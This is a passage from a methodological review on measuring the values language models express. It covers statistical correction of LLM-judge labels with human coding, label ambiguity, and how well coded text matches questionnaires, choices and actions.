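where *s*²(difference) is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences and *s*²(judge) is the variance of the judge's labels. *N* is usually so large that the first term decides the result.

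Suppose the judge labels 10,000 of the wordy model's texts and people also code 400 of them. People find the value in 84 of the 400 texts and the judge finds it in 116, because it misses 16 of the 84 and wrongly adds 48 others. The table compares five ways of using these labels, assuming that every text answers a different prompt.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | 28% | 0.9 |
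| Human labels only | 21% | 4.0 |
| Solving for the true share | 19.5% | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 20.5% | 3.3 |

Using the judge's labels alone gives the narrowest interval, but the estimate is wrong. Full correction is barely more precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge makes so many mistakes that the differences between its labels and the human ones vary almost as much as the human labels do. Correction would help much more with the brief model, reducing the margin of error from 3.9 points with human labels alone to 2.9. In that case, the judge's labels would improve precision as much as about 340 extra human labels.

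The last row comes from a refinement in *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge a weight λ:

human share in the subset + λ × (judge's share of all texts − judge's share in the subset)

With λ = 1 this is the full correction, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.5. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge, so a poor choice only makes it less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the full correction is more precise than solving for the true share when samples are large.

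Coding a separate subset for each model makes correction expensive, since comparing 20 models with 400 texts each would take 8,000 human labels.

### Regressions and unequal sampling

Researchers often want more than a single share. They may ask whether a model supports security more often in Hindi than in English when the topic is the same, which calls for a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It gives every text an adjusted label

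*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π)(*y* − *g*)

Here *y* is the human label, and *g* is a statistical model's prediction of *y* from the judge's label and other facts about the text. *R* is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the text for human coding. The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted labels.

Suppose a text has a one-in-ten chance of selection, *g* is 0.7, and people would label the value absent (0). If the researcher selects the text, its adjusted label is 0.7 − 0.7/0.1 = −6.3. Otherwise it stays at 0.7. A label of −6.3 makes no sense for a single text, but the average over many such draws is 0.1 × (−6.3) + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0, which is the human label.

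Texts can have different probabilities of being chosen for coding, which helps with rare values. Humility is so rare in the ValueEval sentences that a random 400 would probably contain only one example. A researcher could instead code half of the texts that the judge marks for humility and 2 per cent of the rest. The correction still works because the researcher knows both probabilities.

However, every text must have some chance of being selected for human coding. If people code only the texts on which judges disagree, their labels can't correct a score, because nobody has checked the texts on which judges agree.

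Even highly accurate labels can need correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automated labels were right 90 per cent of the time, yet 95 per cent intervals from the uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when the judge makes more errors in one group of texts than in another, as it did with the wordy model.

### What correction costs

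In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including tasks on stance, ideology and hate speech, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

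Without correction, the analysis found a significant difference in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. A sound test at the usual threshold would produce such false positives 5 per cent of the time. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, didn't solve the problem.

Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for significance. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could have produced a significant difference for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models to choose from, the figure was still 69.7 per cent. Anyone comparing value profiles should therefore choose the judge and its prompt in advance, or publish the results from every combination they try.

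Correction greatly reduced false positives. One method, which has people code more of the texts that a model is likely to get wrong, brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction.

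Correcting for label errors unavoidably loses some power to detect real differences. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain, so it reports more differences, both real and spurious. A corrected analysis reports fewer because it reflects how little a few hundred human labels can establish.

Human labels did surprisingly well on their own. A random sample of 100 kept false positives at around 10 per cent. With 1,000, human labels alone gave a better balance between false positives and missed effects, on average, than any method that used a model. They still led to the wrong conclusion about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 31 to 50 per cent for models without human help. Labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk only when researchers had very few human labels.

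This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-chosen weight should make a judge at least slightly useful. But the weight has to be estimated, and a small subset may give a poor estimate. The models were also much weaker than current ones, with GPT-4o among the best.

In a newer test, *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B label opinion in news sentences, hate speech in comments and types of protest event. Wang and Li asked the models for a probability for every category, rather than keeping only the chosen one, and used the probabilities in design-based supervised learning. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the regression estimates had less error than estimates from the same number of human labels alone, with reductions of 8 to 21 per cent.

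The details of the correction mattered. When Wang and Li kept only the chosen category and applied the full correction without a weight, all three models gave worse results on hate speech and protest events than human labels alone. On the protest data, the uncorrected labels came closest. A judge can be accurate enough that correction adds more noise than it removes, but researchers need human labels to find out whether it is.

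The newer result doesn't overturn the older one, because one study counted wrong conclusions and the other measured the size of errors. For value profiles, a sensible approach is to have people code a few hundred texts per model, apply a weighted or learned correction, and publish the corrected estimate beside the one from the human labels alone. If the two estimates differ by much more than their margins of error, there is probably a mistake in the sampling or the calculation.

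### When the human labels are in doubt

Every correction described so far assumes the human labels are correct. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that even carefully prepared reference labels can contain errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* goes further and rejects the presumption that the human label should be preferred whenever a person and a model disagree, since people often disagree with each other about the same texts.

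The objection is serious for values. In the subset from the wordy model, people found the value in 21 per cent of the texts. A strict coder might find it in 15 per cent and a generous one in 27. With the same judge and texts, prediction-powered inference would then give 14 per cent using the strict coder's labels and 26 using the generous coder's. The correction moves a score towards what these coders would have said about every text, and the margin of 3.9 points doesn't account for the choice of coders.

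Some human errors are slips that an expert could correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to this situation. The judge scores every text, two coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the label for a random part of that sample. Each text then gets the adjusted label

*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π)(*m* − *g*) + (*RV*/πρ)(*a* − *m*)

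The prediction *g* uses the judge's score, while *m* also uses the two coders' labels. *V* is 1 if the expert reviewed the text, ρ is the probability of that review, and *a* is the expert's label. The middle term uses the coders' labels to correct the judge, and the last term uses the expert's label to correct the coders.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data and on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments coded for personal attacks. Regressions that treated the coders' majority label as the truth produced 95 per cent intervals that never contained the true value. A majority vote keeps any mistakes the coders have in common. For simple proportions in the simulations, the coders' errors nearly cancelled out, but the intervals were too narrow and contained the true proportion only 43 to 82 per cent of the time.

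The new method's intervals contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time. In the simulations with reasonably good coders and in the Wikipedia test, its errors were 10 to 17 per cent smaller than with the expert's labels alone. When the coders were poor and the expert reviewed few texts, it was barely more accurate than the expert's labels alone. Researchers can send more of the disputed texts to the expert, but they also have to send some undisputed ones, because otherwise nobody would catch the errors that coders share.

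If the expert is biased, the corrected score will be biased in the same way. The method is therefore better for correcting mistakes than for resolving differences in interpretation. An expert could choose between the two readings of the post about thanking a teacher, but that wouldn't make the other one wrong.

For ambiguous texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes calculating the range of possible scores. The share of texts expressing a value is lowest if every ambiguous text is counted as lacking it, and highest if every one is counted as expressing it. Suppose 15 of a model's 100 answers are ambiguous about tradition, and 14 of the other 85 clearly support it. The share supporting tradition is then between 14 and 29 per cent. The calculation assumes that the labels on the clear texts are right.

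A researcher can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without having people review them all. Several models label every text, and the texts on which they disagree are a first guess at the ambiguous ones. People then check a random subset, and the researcher uses their judgements to correct the estimated share, as in prediction-powered inference. For example, if the models disagree on 20 per cent of all texts and 19 per cent of the subset, but people judge 14 per cent of the subset to be ambiguous, the corrected estimate is 20 − (19 − 14) = 15 per cent. When in doubt, people should call a text ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow, while wrongly including one only makes it wider than necessary.

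The range of possible scores is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts, which limits its use for values. If a third of the answers were ambiguous, the range would span 33 points, more than most differences between models. But two models can differ even if their ranges overlap, because the overlap may depend on a coder reading ambiguous texts strictly for one model and generously for the other. The comparison can still hold if every coder ranks the models the same way.

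## Whether coded text agrees with questionnaires and behaviour

A corrected score still describes only the kind of text the researcher collected. If 60 per cent of a model's answers to career questions support security, the researcher needs separate evidence for each claim about how the model answers other questions, responds to real users or acts.

### From a coded text to what a model does

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | A common way it fails |
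|---|---|---|
| These answers support security | People code the answers blind | The model was following instructions or being polite |
| The model supports security across prompts | Answers on many topics, in several wordings and types of text | A phrase in the prompt suggested the value |
| It would do so for real users | Coded samples of real conversations | Real users reveal their own views and the model mirrors them |
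| Security guides what the model does | Records of its actions when something is at stake | The model advises one thing and does another |

Researchers can test for several of these failures. When a user asks for a letter against leaving a safe job, the researcher can also request the opposite letter. If the model writes both equally readily, neither is good evidence of its priorities. To detect mirroring, the researcher can vary only the views the user reveals, as Timoneda did. In role-play, the coded values belong at least partly to the character, so those texts need a separate score. Politeness, such as "Your family's customs clearly matter" before advice to ignore them, is mostly a coding problem, which coders can solve by recording whether the text supports or opposes each value.

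Good evidence for two neighbouring claims doesn't establish a link between the first and the last. Suppose that models' scores on test prompts correlate at 0.7 with their scores in real conversations, and that these correlate at 0.6 with what the models do. The correlation between test scores and actions must then lie within

0.7 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²))

which runs from −0.15 to 0.99. A researcher who wants to predict actions from coded test answers therefore has to compare the two directly.

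Researchers can also check coded text against a questionnaire. If both measure the same priorities, they should rank a model's values similarly. If the rankings differ, one of the measures may be wrong, or the model may behave differently in the two tasks.

### Questionnaires and the probability of prepared answers

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaire profiles with profiles based on how likely eight open-weight models were to produce prepared responses to real queries. They took 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five prepared responses. They did not code free text, because they considered labels on open answers too error-prone.

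The responses came with value labels from an earlier study, in which 681 people filled in a Schwartz questionnaire and rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. A response was labelled "tradition", for example, if people who valued tradition more tended to rate it as more similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30). A model's score for a value is the average log-probability of the responses with that label, with each query counting equally.

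Two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The probability profiles correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. For individual models, the correlation with the longer questionnaire ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B.

Song and colleagues think the gap arises partly because the questionnaire items make it obvious which values they measure. When asked whether an item measured a given value, the models did fairly well on the questionnaires (F1 of about 0.7) but very badly on the prepared responses (0.09, including labels for personality traits). A model that recognises an item about helping others can give it the same high rating as every other such item. After the team rewrote the items of the longer questionnaire to make the values less obvious, the values explained 43 per cent of the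 variation in ratings, down from 53. But this share fell in only five of the eight models, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

The contrast was sharper when the researchers told models to answer as a man, a woman, an older person and so on. They compared the resulting changes in the models' profiles with differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. On the longer questionnaire, the changes resembled the human differences (an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). In the probability profiles, the similarity was −0.03. A model may therefore fill in a questionnaire as an older person would without giving higher probability to the responses an older person would identify with.

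The study is good evidence that questionnaire scores don't predict this measure, but the measure has weaknesses. Longer responses have lower probabilities. If every token had a probability of one half, a 40-token response would have a log-probability of −28 and a 60-token response −42. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis per token and still found the gap. However, the published formula doesn't compare a response with the other four answers to the same query, so a value can score low because its responses belong to queries whose answers are hard to predict. On this measure, all eight models ranked power higher and hedonism lower than they did on the longer questionnaire, which could reflect the prepared responses as much as the models.

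Noise would also lower the correlations. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.74 and the probability profile only 0.3, even a perfect underlying match would give a correlation of about 0.47 (the square root of 0.74 × 0.3). The observed 0.31 would then be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.66.

The labels also record who identifies with a response rather than what it expresses. *STONIC* compared similar labels with five automatic methods for finding values in text, and the typical correlation was near zero. A coder reading the 520 responses might therefore assign values quite different from the labels.

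### Ratings, choices and free answers from the same model

*STONIC* comes closer to testing coded text because it had models write their own answers. It used 5,144 situations, such as moral dilemmas and everyday conflicts. Models rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote a short answer without seeing any options. They also filled in a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. The table shows how similarly the tasks ranked the ten values.

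| Comparison | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The first three figures come from 17 versions of open-weight models and the last from 14. The questionnaire used different material from the other tasks, which may partly explain its poor match. The drop from 0.73 to 0.43 is harder to explain that way, because the situations were the same. GLM-4.7's top values were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings but security and achievement in the free answers.

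Some of the disagreement probably comes from the labelling. The main scoring method, which used ValueLlama, found no value in 47 per cent of the free answers. No model version met the study's requirement for enough scorable text in all four collections of situations, so the paper treats these correlations as exploratory.

When the models later had to choose between a free answer they had written and a prepared one, all 17 versions with enough data chose their own more often. On a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to +1 (always their own), the median was 0.79. This could mean that free answers reflect stable priorities, but the models may also have chosen their own answers because the wording was familiar or because those answers fit the situation better.

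### Why plausible scores are not enough

The idea that free text shows a model's values more accurately than ratings do predates these studies. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four American and four Chinese models on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies. In the closed version, models took a role in an imaginary company and rated statements from 1 to 7. In the open version, they answered 900 questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit, and briefly explained each answer. Four model judges scored these answers, and a regression weighted the judges' scores to match human ratings.

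Karinshak and colleagues preferred the open version for three main reasons. The models' open scores were more alike, which seemed likely given their overlapping training data. The open scores also seemed more believable when compared with the human survey results. And a model writing freely can't favour one end of a rating scale, as GLM-4 seemed to do when it gave high ratings on almost every dimension.

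The last reason is sound, but the other two assume that the researcher already knows roughly what the right scores are. Similar scores could also come from having the same judges rate every model. On 72 held-out responses, the judges' combined scores differed from human ratings by 0.64 points on average. That supports the scoring of the answers, but it doesn't show that the answers reveal what a model would favour elsewhere.

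The closed scores may also look stranger than they are because they were not reversed. In the paper's sample item, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", so a model that agrees that its company stresses order gets a low score for avoiding uncertainty. The paper does not mention reversing such scores. The table shows how reversing them would change the American models' averages on four dimensions.

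| Dimension | Closed, as published | Closed, reversed | Open | People in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 2.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Future orientation | 2.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Humane orientation | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

With reversal, the closed scores are closer than the open scores to the human scores on these four dimensions, and on six of the nine overall. This is only a rough check, since some items may have been worded in the opposite direction. But if methods are judged by how close their scores are to human scores, a scoring choice could decide which one looks better.

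The two versions also ask about different things. The sample closed item asks what an imaginary company stresses, while the bonus question asks what the model would decide, so a model could accurately describe a typical company as hierarchical and still recommend speaking up to the boss.

### World Values Survey questions as requests for advice

For each of the 55 survey items in Pourdavood's study, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the original question five times and a request for advice on the same subject once. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out. Another instance of the same model then placed each piece of advice on the survey's scale.

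The paper concludes that Claude expresses the same values in both formats, but it doesn't report how closely the two scores matched on each item. The country comparisons also use the direct answers, which fell outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough data.

The advice scores could not have matched some of these extremes, because the judge never scored advice above 9 on a ten-point scale. Claude's direct answer on homosexuality was 10, above the highest national average of 9.02, but a 9 for its advice would put Claude inside the human range. A reader couldn't tell whether the advice was more moderate than the direct answer or the judge was avoiding the end of the scale.

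Advice can also fit several survey answers. A parent who rates homosexuality at 5 might still think that another parent should support their son. The judge's score therefore includes a guess about the principle behind the advice. A human coder agreed closely with the judge on 40 responses (a weighted kappa of 0.93), but both may have made the same guesses.

Adding a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" changed the coded position of the advice in only about a quarter of cases, and none of the 12 countries tested produced a significant overall shift. This is evidence against the advice simply mirroring views common in the user's country, though a user who described their own beliefs might have had more effect.

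Claude also refused direct questions more often when it was not instructed to pick the option that best represented its view (44.4 per cent of the time instead of 14.9 per cent). On the 33 items it answered in both conditions, its answers were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98), so the instruction mainly changed which values the researcher could observe. The missing answers could still distort a profile. Khan and Casper (2025) warn in *Randomness, Not Representation* that a narrow or selective set of results can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural leanings.

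### Evidence that models are fairly consistent

The largest study with contrary results is *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). It compared answers to more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open formats. The larger models were relatively consistent on all four comparisons.

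Their measure of inconsistency is based on the distance between sets of answers. It is 0 when a model gives the same answers every time and about 0.46 when it switches completely from support to opposition. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29. Some inconsistency is therefore normal, and a mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its free text isn't enough to show that it has no stable position.

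Most models answered related questions somewhat less consistently in the open format. Llama 3 labelled the stance of the open answers, and its labels agreed well with those of two other models (median kappa 0.7), but no humans coded the answers. Humans didn't answer the open questions either, so the comparison with them covers only the closed format.

These results seem to conflict with the Political Compass study, in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral often switched sides when the format changed. Moore and colleagues attribute part of the difference to model size. The topic also matters, since models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

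A model can also keep the same stances across formats while its value profiles agree only weakly, as they do in *STONIC*. For example, it can support legal euthanasia in both formats but appeal to personal freedom in one and relief from suffering in the other. A ranking of ten values can also differ in more ways than a choice between support and opposition.

More recent studies suggest that broad patterns in models' answers are often more stable than the exact figures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) included opinion-poll questions in several formats and found that free text mainly changed the spread of the answers rather than their position on the scale. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions. The models' ranking stayed much the same when the role, topic, language or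 temperature changed, even though their scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale.

A model's stated willingness to pay can change greatly with the question format. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Haiku's typical answer for the highest annual tax it would pay ranged from $575 to $1,650 across scenarios. In a yes-or-no vote, it accepted a $3,000 tax every time, even though the vote question described a lower income. A tendency to say yes could explain the difference.

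A model can give different answers to the same closed question. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared eight models, answers from the same model differed 13 per cent of the time on average, and answers from different models differed 22 per cent of the time. The same-model rate was 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 but 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a single run of DeepSeek would be a poor standard for checking coded text.

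### From advice to action

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing one kind of answer with another. Rakshit and colleagues found only a modest match between GPT-4o's stated ratings and its coded advice. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions barely predicted how people rated their behaviour. In both studies, the behaviour consisted of text the models wrote.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to behaviour. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions, each serving one of Schwartz's values. Ten models and 47 people then repeatedly chose one of four actions. The values behind these choices correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so a weak match between questionnaires and choices is not unique to models.

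The choices were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The people's average profile correlated with the models' at 0.99. This may be because the models have learned typical human priorities, or because the actions written for some values were better advice. If the "power" option usually involves threatening a colleague, nearly everyone will avoid it, including people who value power.

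Choosing an action from a list has no consequences, so it is still weak evidence of what a model would do. Kovač and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, found correlations below 0.3 between models' measured values and their behaviour in a donation task. Coded values predicted safety more accurately in the GPV study, but they came from answers to the safety benchmark's own prompts.

A better test would have the same models advise and act. In one set of tasks, a user would ask whether to pay extra for a refundable flight. In another, the model would book a flight with a fixed budget and no instruction about refunds. Coders would label the advice without seeing the bookings, and the researcher would check whether models that recommend the refundable fare more often also buy it more often. The prices and the chance of cancellation should vary, because a model that buys a refundable ticket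 for one extra dollar has given up very little for security.
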